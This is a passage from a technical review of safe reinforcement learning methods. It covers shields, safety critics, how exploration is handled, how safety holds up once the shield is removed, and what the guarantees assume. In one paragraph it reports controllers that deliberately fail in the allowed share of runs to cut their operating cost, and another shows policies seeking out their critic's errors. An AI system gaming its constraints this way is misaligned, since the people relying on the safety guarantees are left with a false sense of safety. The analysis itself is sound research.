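Bethell and colleagues tested USC on six simulated tasks, with five runs of each. All the agents build on DDPG, a standard learning algorithm for continuous actions. The table shows the average cost per episode during training, with the average reward in brackets.

| Task | Budget | DDPG alone | Ordinary safety critic | CSC | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
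| Car, 9 hazards | 1.0 | 1.05 (6.57) | 1.02 (6.60) | 1.03 (6.56) | 0.96 (6.55) |
| Car, 20 hazards | 5.0 | 5.36 (8.74) | 5.65 (7.54) | 5.28 (8.65) | 5.05 (8.84) |
| Car, buttons, easier | 5.0 | 9.50 (6.20) | 5.96 (5.12) | 5.57 (5.48) | 6.02 (6.38) |
| Car, buttons, harder | 5.0 | 10.30 (7.51) | 4.04 (2.48) | 6.49 (6.45) | 6.32 (7.69) |
| Robot arm | 5.0 | 8.19 (−4.36) | 3.18 (1.98) | 3.91 (−1.53) | 3.20 (3.92) |
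| Two-legged runner | 0.1 | 21.82 (5.71) | 0.32 (3.19) | 2.71 (4.13) | 0.20 (3.76) |

*Safe But Not Sorry* reports that USC cut violations by up to 40% while achieving higher rewards in nearly all settings. In the conference version (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026), the figure of nearly 40% comes from the easier button task and compares USC with DDPG alone, which has no safety mechanism. Compared with CSC, which uses a conservative critic, USC had an 8% higher cost and a 16% higher reward in that task, and a 3% lower cost and a 19% higher reward in the harder button task. In these two tasks, USC's advantage over CSC was mostly in reward.

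In four of the six tasks, USC's average cost was still above the budget. Many of the differences in cost are also small compared with the stated errors. In the task with 20 hazards, for example, USC's cost was 0.23 below CSC's, and both figures had errors of more than 1.2.

The other comparison methods were CPO, RCPO and PID Lagrangian. PID Lagrangian had the lowest cost in three of the four car tasks, but its rewards there were much lower. In ten test runs of the harder button task after training, the agents with PID Lagrangian and with the ordinary critic incurred no cost but never reached the button. The agent with CSC reached it in 80% of runs and the one with USC in all of them. Neither of the agents that failed had a conservative critic, so something else must have made them too cautious, perhaps the weight of the Lagrangian penalty.

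Without the refinement step, USC had a higher cost in every task, but it earned more reward on the two-legged runner (6.64, compared with 3.76 with refinement). USC took up to twice as long to train as the other methods.

### Allowing what experience has not ruled out

USC still tends to overestimate danger. Brorholt and colleagues tested both robust shields, which use the worst case in an action's risk range, and optimistic shields, which use the best case. If an action's risk could be anywhere from 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

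They combined both kinds of shield with two ways of calculating the range. One uses Hoeffding's inequality, and the other, their default, is linearly updating intervals (LUI). LUI gives the starting range the weight of five to ten trials and narrows it as real trials accumulate. They also tested a shield based on a single estimate of each probability, with some made-up counts added at the start.

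Each shield's settings determine how much data it needs. Suppose an action either causes an accident or does not, and the limit is 5%. Suppose also that the LUI range initially spans almost 0 to 1 and the Hoeffding intervals must cover 400 uncertain transitions.

| Shield | Before any trials | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, LUI | Blocks the action | 190 trials without an accident |
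| Robust, Hoeffding | Blocks the action | About 1,800 trials without an accident |
| Single estimate | Blocks the action | 162 trials without an accident |
| Optimistic, LUI | Allows the action | One accident within the first nine trials |
| Optimistic, Hoeffding | Allows the action | About 1,800 trials, if 180 of them are accidents |

An optimistic shield with Hoeffding intervals would allow an action with a 10% accident rate for a very long time. The learner would probably stop taking it sooner, since it also receives a penalty for each violation. With LUI, the optimistic shield reacts after far fewer accidents, but only when the program next rebuilds it.

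A robust shield gets most of its data on blocked actions from the 5% of steps on which the agent explores at random and bypasses the shield. With five actions available, the agent tries a particular blocked action this way on 1% of its visits to a state. Collecting 190 trials would take about 19,000 visits, and 1,800 trials would take 180,000.

This shortage of data can reduce the agent's reward. In the gravity-well task, the agent earned an average reward of 19.9 with a shield computed from the true probabilities, and 4.5% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. With the default robust shield, a similar share of episodes were unsafe (3.9%), but the reward was only 8.3. Without a shield, the agent earned 30.4, and 99.2% of episodes were unsafe.

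More frequent rebuilding did not reliably help. In the gravity task, when Brorholt and colleagues rebuilt the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, unsafe episodes fell from 8.2% to none, but the average reward fell from 12.9 to −2.3. In the simulated aircraft task, the same change increased unsafe episodes from 7.0% to 12.9%. One possible reason is that an early rebuild restricts the agent to its first acceptable route. An optimistic shield avoids this by letting the agent try alternatives until they prove unsafe.

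Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and making it stricter over time, which reverses conservative initialisation. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) similarly recommends a permanent shield, used after training, that treats every unexplored action as a violation. Such a shield would prevent exploration, so the agent uses a more permissive one during training.

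The method in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the main policy cautious and uses a second policy to collect the data. The second policy favours actions that could earn a high reward and whose lowest plausible cost is within the budget.

All three approaches accept more risk during training to get better data. This may be reasonable in a simulator or for an agent that can recover from its mistakes, but not for the robot beside the drop, whose first fall would end its training.

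### When the shield comes off

An agent that trains behind a shield may earn a high reward without learning which actions are dangerous. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* with a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake loses if it collides with the other snake or itself. Their shield blocked moves with too high a risk of collision within a limited number of steps.

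Könighofer and colleagues compared "informed" shields, which gave the agent a reward of −100 for every move they blocked, with shields that only blocked moves. One agent's reward scheme encouraged it to cut off its opponent. After training, the researchers ran each version of this agent for 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

| Shield during training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
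|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Blocks moves above 1% risk, no feedback | 698 | 906 |
| Blocks moves above 1% risk, −100 for each | 776 | 919 |
| Blocks moves above 50% risk, −100 for each | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four versions did about equally well. With it off, the agent trained without a shield did best, and the one that got no feedback about blocked moves did worst. An agent never finds out what a blocked move leads to, so it can keep rating that move highly.

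Even the informed agents learned less about safety than the unprotected one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this is because the −100 penalty applied to moves that might lead to a collision later, not to the moves that directly caused one. The size of the penalty may also have mattered. A lost game reduced the agent's score by 100 points, so a move with a 2% chance of losing had an expected loss of about 2 points, but the strict shield gave it the same −100 as a fatal move. As with the flat cost estimate, an agent trained this way cannot distinguish a slightly risky move from a disastrous one.

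In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023), Carr, Jansen and colleagues got a better result by removing the shield gradually. They used six grid worlds in which the agent could not fully observe its surroundings, and a shield built with knowledge of all possible transitions. After 1,000 episodes, they either switched the shield off or applied it with decreasing probability. The agent continued to learn in both cases. The table shows the number of violations for 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks.

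| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

The agents whose shield faded out stayed almost perfectly safe. The shield was still active for some of the learning period, so it must account for part of the low number of safety violations then.

The outcomes most likely differed because Carr and colleagues' agents could learn from real accidents as they lost their protection, whereas Könighofer and colleagues tested fixed policies. But continued learning was not enough by itself, since the agents that lost their shield suddenly also kept learning and had accidents in almost half of the remaining 4,000 episodes. A fading shield occasionally lets a dangerous action through, so the agent experiences the consequence while still protected at most other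 steps.

Differences between the tasks may also have contributed. In the grid worlds, rewards were rare and unprotected agents often failed to find them, so a period of shielded training gave the agent a large head start. In Snake, the unprotected agent learned the game well. The opponent also moved, and the rewards encouraged the agent to get close to it, so a policy that had never practised near-collisions was at a greater disadvantage.

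### Feedback that shows which way to change

Refusing an action can hide information from the learner even if every refusal is correct. Suppose the steepest safe steering angle is 0.3 and the shield replaces anything steeper with 0.3. Proposals of 0.4 and 0.9 then lead to the same movement and the same reward, so the agent cannot tell that 0.4 was nearly right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. If the learner treats the shield as part of the environment, its critic has to learn that these proposals are equivalent. If training instead passes the gradient through the shield, the part of the gradient that would move the proposal back towards 0.3 disappears. In the paper's experiments, aliasing did more harm when the gradient passed through the shield.

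A common remedy is to penalise the agent in proportion to the size of the correction, which is 0.1 for the first proposal and 0.6 for the second. This gives the agent a reason to move towards 0.3 from either proposal. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often did better than constant penalties or no penalty. With suitable remedies, passing the gradient through the shield could match or outperform the other approach.

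In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained drone controllers with a shield and penalised the square of the shield's correction to each action. A controller trained without the shield may keep proposing actions that the shield must correct later, which makes the drone's movements jerky. Training with the shield and the penalty made flight smoother, in simulation and on a real drone, and removed violations during training. An ideal learner would eventually stop proposing unsafe actions, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that this is not guaranteed in practice, and they evaluated the controllers with the shield on.

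Some recent work keeps the shield on after training by design. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a shield can learn the best safe policy by maximising reward alone, provided the same shield stays on afterwards. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same shield in training and deployment, because the policy learns to avoid unnecessary interventions. *FAITH* (2026) also leaves safety out of the reward and deploys the policy with its shield, but that shield is a learned approximation, so the paper's safety result does not guarantee that the deployed controller is safe.

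Keeping the shield also preserves its errors. If it blocks safe actions, the policy can adapt to the restriction but cannot gain the reward those actions would have earned.

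## What the guarantees promise and what they assume

A designer who never turns off a shield relies on its guarantee for as long as the system runs. Researchers use "safe" to mean several different guarantees, and most of the theorems behind them depend on conditions that no one can verify from training data.

### Promises that share the word "safe"

The most common promise is that a policy's expected discounted cost stays within the budget, $J_c(\pi) \le d$. It allows a bad run as long as other runs make up for it. Another promise limits the probability that a run contains any violation at all. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as staying in a safe set $\bar C$ for a whole run of $T$ steps:

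$$\Pr\big(s_t \in \bar C \text{ at every step } t\big) \ge 1-p .$$

A limit on expected cost and a limit on the probability of a violation are related but not equivalent. If every step outside the safe set costs 1, a run with any violation costs at least 1, so an undiscounted expected cost of at most $p$ also keeps the probability of a violation at or below $p$. Discounting weakens this bound. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at the last of 100 steps adds only 0.37 to the cost, so a discounted budget of 0.05 allows a violation probability of up to 13.5%. Conversely, a limit on the probability of a violation can still allow a high expected cost. A robot that strays into a forbidden area in 5% of its runs and stays there for 50 steps each time meets a 5% limit, but its expected undiscounted cost is 2.5, which is 50 times a budget of 0.05.

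For costs that build up gradually, *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds $d$. The strictest version of this constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets that probability to zero.

Under a training guarantee, every policy the agent uses while learning meets one of these limits. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that there is a probability of at least $1-2\delta$ that the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. They point out that this guarantees nothing about the cost of an individual run.

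### When the average hides the worst runs

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a cost budget of 25 that has no cost in 90 runs and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within the budget, but one run in ten has a cost four times the limit. They therefore also report the average cost of the worst 10% of runs, which is 100 in this example.

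They measured both averages for five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, again with a budget of 25, running each trained policy for 100 episodes. CPO was the only algorithm with an average cost within the budget (19), but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Its return was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the algorithms that went over budget. Across all the combinations they tested, the average cost of the worst tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Each result comes from only one to four training runs, but the excess is too large for that to matter much.

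Penalising the worst runs during training did not solve the problem in the navigation task with many hazards. As Tetteh and Fleming made the penalties stronger, the return fell towards zero, but the cost of the worst tenth of runs stayed above about 130. In two running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the worst runs within budget and kept a good return. Even an ordinary Lagrangian penalty worked there with a lower target budget. Their explanation is that the worst runs can be controlled only where a policy can reliably be both safe and successful.

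An average also doesn't show how a run's cost is spread over time. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compare two paths with similar total costs. The longest unbroken stretch in the danger zone is eight steps on one path and three on the other. They argue that the longer stretch is more harmful and that the agent learns less from it about where the danger begins.

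Limiting the probability of a violation has a different weakness. Only the first violation in a run counts, so a controller may reduce its operating cost (the cost of carrying out the task, not a safety cost) by failing on purpose in the permitted share of runs. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) reports such behaviour. In its simplest environment, the average operating cost was 16.38 for safe runs, 0.96 for unsafe runs and 9.84 overall, which implies that about 42% of runs were unsafe. The proposed remedy counts only the operating cost of safe runs, so a low operating cost in an unsafe run no longer benefits the controller. The average operating cost of unsafe runs then rose to 6.85, but by the same calculation about 39% of runs were still unsafe, presumably because the limit allowed it.

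### Combining confidence with risk

Many guarantees contain two probabilities. Suppose that a shield's bound is wrong with probability $\delta = 0.05$ and that, if it is right, a run fails with probability at most $p = 0.01$. In the worst case, a wrong bound always leads to failure, so the total risk of a run is at most

$$\delta + (1-\delta)\,p = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.0595 .$$

More data can reduce the first probability, $\delta$. In the model with 400 transitions, the robot needed 1,888 fall-free trials of each step to keep its path within a 5% risk limit at 95% confidence. At 99.9% confidence it would need about 2,650, or 40% more. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $p = 0.01$, the total risk is at most 1.1%. More data cannot bring this bound below 1%, because $p$ doesn't depend on the data. To go lower, the designer has to choose a smaller $p$, which usually reduces reward.

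The two probabilities also have different effects when many robots use the same shield. If the bound is right, a thousand runs produce at most ten failures on average. If it is wrong, it is wrong for every robot, and all thousand runs may fail. The 5.95% figure averages over these two cases, so it is a poor guide to a particular fleet's failure rate.

The $2\delta$ in Vignola and colleagues' theorem covers two ways of being wrong. Their algorithm draws $M$ possible versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if it fits a tightened budget in all of them. One $\delta$ covers the confidence region, and the other covers the chance that none of the versions is close to the truth. To keep that chance at or below $\delta$, they need

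$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-m(B^2/2+\phi)}\big)} ,$$

where $m$ is the number of state dimensions, $B$ is the norm bound and $\phi$ is a positive number that grows as "close" becomes stricter. With four dimensions and $\delta = 0.05$, this is at least 8,900 versions for $B = 2$ and 197 million for $B = 3$, even if $\phi$ is close to zero. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice. An agent that uses fewer may well be safe, but the theorem no longer provides the confidence level.

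Neither probability includes the chance that the theorem's assumptions are false. If a designer puts that chance at 10%, the limit on total risk in the first example rises from 5.95% to 15.4%. Collecting more data of the same kind may not reduce the extra risk.

### How a policy finds the critic's errors

Suppose a critic rates 99 out of 100 actions correctly but rates one dangerous action as safe. An agent that picks actions at random takes the dangerous one 1% of the time. But a trained policy picks the most rewarding action that the shield permits. If that is the misjudged action, the policy takes it every time. The dangerous action may well be the most rewarding one, since shortcuts and high speeds often bring both higher reward and higher risk.

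Reward estimates are less sensitive to this kind of error. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) notes that errors in a reward critic do no harm if they leave the ranking of actions unchanged. A cost critic must also estimate the size of the cost correctly.

Statisticians call the general effect the winner's curse. According to *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), it can occur even when a model is highly accurate on its training data. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, show how severe it can be when a program optimises a design under a learned constraint. Their proof uses two numbers $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1. A design is acceptable if $u+v \le 1$, but the learned constraint ignores $u$ and requires only $v \le 1$.

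A conformal margin of 0.9 tightens the learned constraint to $v \le 0.1$ and covers the error at 90% of random points. If the objective increases with both $u$ and $v$, the optimiser returns $v = 0.1$ and $u = 1$. Their sum is 1.1, so the design is unacceptable. Raising the coverage to 99% lowers $v$ to 0.01 and the sum to 1.01, so the optimiser still returns an unacceptable design every time.

In their experiments, which included the design of a water network, a margin covered about 90% of random inputs but as few as 17% of the designs the optimiser chose. The experiments did not involve reinforcement learning, and a policy that picks actions partly at random optimises less strongly than an exact optimiser. But training a policy to get as much reward as a critic permits creates a similar pressure towards actions the margin does not cover.

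Reweighting the calibration data, as some conformal methods do, cannot correct for an exact optimiser's choices, because they often lie exactly on the boundary of what the learned constraint permits. In two of Thind and colleagues' tasks, 64% and 70% of the choices lay there. Random data almost never fall exactly on that boundary, so there are no errors there to reweight.

Their solution is to test the decisions the optimiser makes. For a learning agent, this would mean running the policy together with its shield, preferably in a simulator, and counting failures. If 299 runs pass without a failure, the risk of failure per run is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. But the result applies only to that policy in that environment, so every later update needs a new test.

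An agent can also learn from the failures that its search exposes. In *C-MCTS* (2023), a planner uses a safety critic trained in a detailed simulator. If the critic underestimates a cost, the planner produces unsafe runs, and training on those runs corrects the critic in the next round. This way of finding errors is suitable only where accidents do no harm.

### Bounding the worst error

A guarantee that holds for whatever policy the agent learns generally has to cover the largest error among the actions that policy might choose, because a small average error can include a very large one. For example, an average error of 0.5 percentage points could mean that one action in a hundred is wrong by 50 points and the others are exactly right. ProSh's slack depends on the largest error for the same reason.

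Samples alone cannot establish the critic's largest error when there are infinitely many states and actions, because the critic could be right at every point tested and wrong at the next one. If the error is assumed to change smoothly, a finite number of tests is enough, but that number is often impractically large. Suppose each of the critic's inputs ranges from 0 to 1, and the error can change by at most 0.05 if no input changes by more than 0.05. Testing every combination of ten evenly spaced values per input then determines the error everywhere to within 0.05. This takes a million tests with six inputs and a trillion with twelve. Each test also requires the true risk at that point, which may take hundreds of runs to measure.

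In a small finite environment, the agent can instead sample every action in every state. Lu and Yi do this with a simulator and build a confidence set for each action's next-state probabilities. They then use the worst probabilities in each set to bound the probability that a policy exceeds its budget. Because the sets do not depend on the policy, the bound is valid for every policy if all the sets contain the true probabilities. This includes a policy that an optimiser picks after seeing the data. A grid with 225 states and five actions has about $10^{157}$ policies that always take the same action in a given state, but it needs only 1,125 confidence sets. The robust shield's intervals give the same protection when a policy is chosen using the data.

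If no policy meets a slightly tightened limit, Lu and Yi's algorithm reports that the problem is unresolved, whereas many shields would choose the least dangerous option. They also prove that the number of samples must grow with the inverse square of the safety margin, so halving the margin quadruples this part of the data requirement. Their method assumes that a planner can solve a difficult optimisation problem, which restricts it to small models.

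### Harms that the cost signal misses

A bound on the critic's error does not cover harms that the cost function omits. Suppose the robot's cost is 1 for a fall and 0 for everything else. Hitting a pedestrian then has zero cost, so even a perfect critic would rate the collision as safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls this a specification error and distinguishes it from a prediction error, because a more accurate model would not correct it.

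If the labels miss a random 30% of failures, a 5% limit on labelled failures allows a true failure rate of up to 7.1%. A designer who knows the miss rate can correct for it. But if the labels always miss one kind of harm, the guarantee places no limit on that harm, and the policy will cause it whenever doing so earns more reward.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tested the opposite labelling error, false alarms, in agents that work out safety rules from simple warnings. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, a score that includes safety fell by an average of 15% across five environments, but by 59% in the one where the signal was hardest to interpret. These figures cannot be applied to missed harms, because a false alarm usually makes an agent too cautious, whereas an agent has no reason to change its behaviour after a missed harm.

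### Hidden state and changing dynamics

Without a sensor for ice, the robot's critic can learn only the average risk of crossing the path. If the risk is 1% on dry days and 40% on icy days, and 10% of days are icy, the average is 4.9%. The guarantee on expected cost then holds for a 5% limit, even though the robot crosses on icy days. If half of the days are icy in winter, the average rises to 20.5% and the guarantee no longer holds.

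A shield can allow for hidden state by tracking every state the robot could be in and permitting only actions that are safe in all of them, as the shield that Carr and colleagues used in their grid worlds does. But it can allow only for hidden states that its model includes.

Old data become misleading when the dynamics change. After 1,888 safe trials of each step, a robust shield allows the robot to use the path. If the path then wears down and $q$ rises to 0.01, the risk of falling during a crossing becomes 9.6%, but the shield still counts the old trials as evidence of safety. The intervals don't reveal the change until the robot falls, which takes about ten crossings on average.

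*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested what happens when a planner's model no longer matches its environment. The planner had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden disk or leaving the workspace. With exact distances to these boundaries but an 80% error in its model's speed, it planned a safe route but then violated the constraints in three of five repetitions. When the model was right but the distances were noisy, the planner stopped short of the goal. This may be because a plan passes only if every step looks safe, so a single false alarm can block it. The test used only one small environment, but it shows that exact distances to the boundaries do not ensure safety when an agent's model of its own movement is wrong.

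Even a shield that adapts to recent prediction errors, like that of Kwon and colleagues, needs time to react after a change.

### Delay before the fallback takes effect

A shield may detect danger correctly but act too late if its observations are delayed. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues built shields for a known worst-case delay. Such a shield has only an observation from several steps ago and a record of the actions the agent has chosen since. It computes every state the system could now be in and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. This amounts to choosing actions several steps in advance, so a delay between a command and its effect causes a similar problem.

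These shields were tested in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with reckless drivers. In the shields' simplified model, cars brake at 2 metres per second squared and each step lasts half a second. At 10 metres per second, a car needs 25 metres to stop, and a delay of three steps adds another 15. As expected, the shields braked earlier when the delay was longer. They prevented every collision at an intersection in the situations tested, and protected pedestrians at a crossing. However, inaccuracies in the model sometimes led to pedestrian situations in which the shield had no safe action, but no violation followed.

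Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps. The guarantee holds only if the real delay is no longer than the assumed maximum. If it is one step longer, a car at 10 metres per second travels another 5 metres before it reacts.

### The main methods compared

Some of these conditions can be monitored while the agent is working, but observations can usually only disprove a condition, not confirm it. The table marks these cases as "partly".

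| Method | Promise | Prior knowledge | Error bound | Condition most likely to fail | Can it be checked during use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case shield of Alshiekh and colleagues | No violations | A finite model of everything that can happen | None needed if the model is right | The model includes every possible outcome | Partly: an outcome outside the model disproves it |
| Probabilistic shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Probability of a violation at most $p$ | Exact probabilities of safety-relevant transitions | Computed upper bound on risk | The probabilities are right | Partly, but slowly for rare events |
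| Robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | The same, with a chosen confidence | A finite model, samples of every action, and the transition graph or $p_{\min}$ | Intervals on transition probabilities | The simulator matches the real environment | Partly, but slowly for rare events |
| DOPE | Expected cost within budget in every training run, with a chosen confidence | A strictly safe baseline and its cost | Ranges based on counts | The baseline is as safe as assumed | Partly, from the costs of baseline runs |
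| Conservative Safety Critics, by Bharadhwaj and colleagues | Failure probability near $p$ after each update | None required | Too loose to be useful at ordinary settings | The critic overstates the danger of the actions chosen | Partly, through failures |
| MICE, by Gao and colleagues | Expected cost close to the budget | None required | Too loose to be useful at ordinary settings | New dangers resemble remembered ones | Partly, from the costs of recent runs |
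| ProSh | Expected cost within budget plus slack | None required | Depends on the critic's unknown largest error | The largest error is small | Partly, by comparing consecutive estimates |
| SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues | Expected discounted cost within budget in every training run, with a chosen confidence | A safe fallback, the noise level and limits on the dynamics | Gaussian-process region in theory, ensemble disagreement in practice | The stated uncertainty covers the model's error | Partly: a large prediction error disproves it |
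| Recovery shield of Goodall | A limit on the probability of ever leaving the safe region | A backup controller and its invariant set | Gaussian-process ellipsoids | The model is calibrated early in training | Partly, from prediction errors |
| Adaptive shield of Kwon and colleagues | A limit on the long-run share of steps with a violation | Data from varied physics and a limit on how fast safety can change | Recent prediction errors | An action that passes the check is nearly always available | Yes, by counting the steps at which none of the sampled actions passes |
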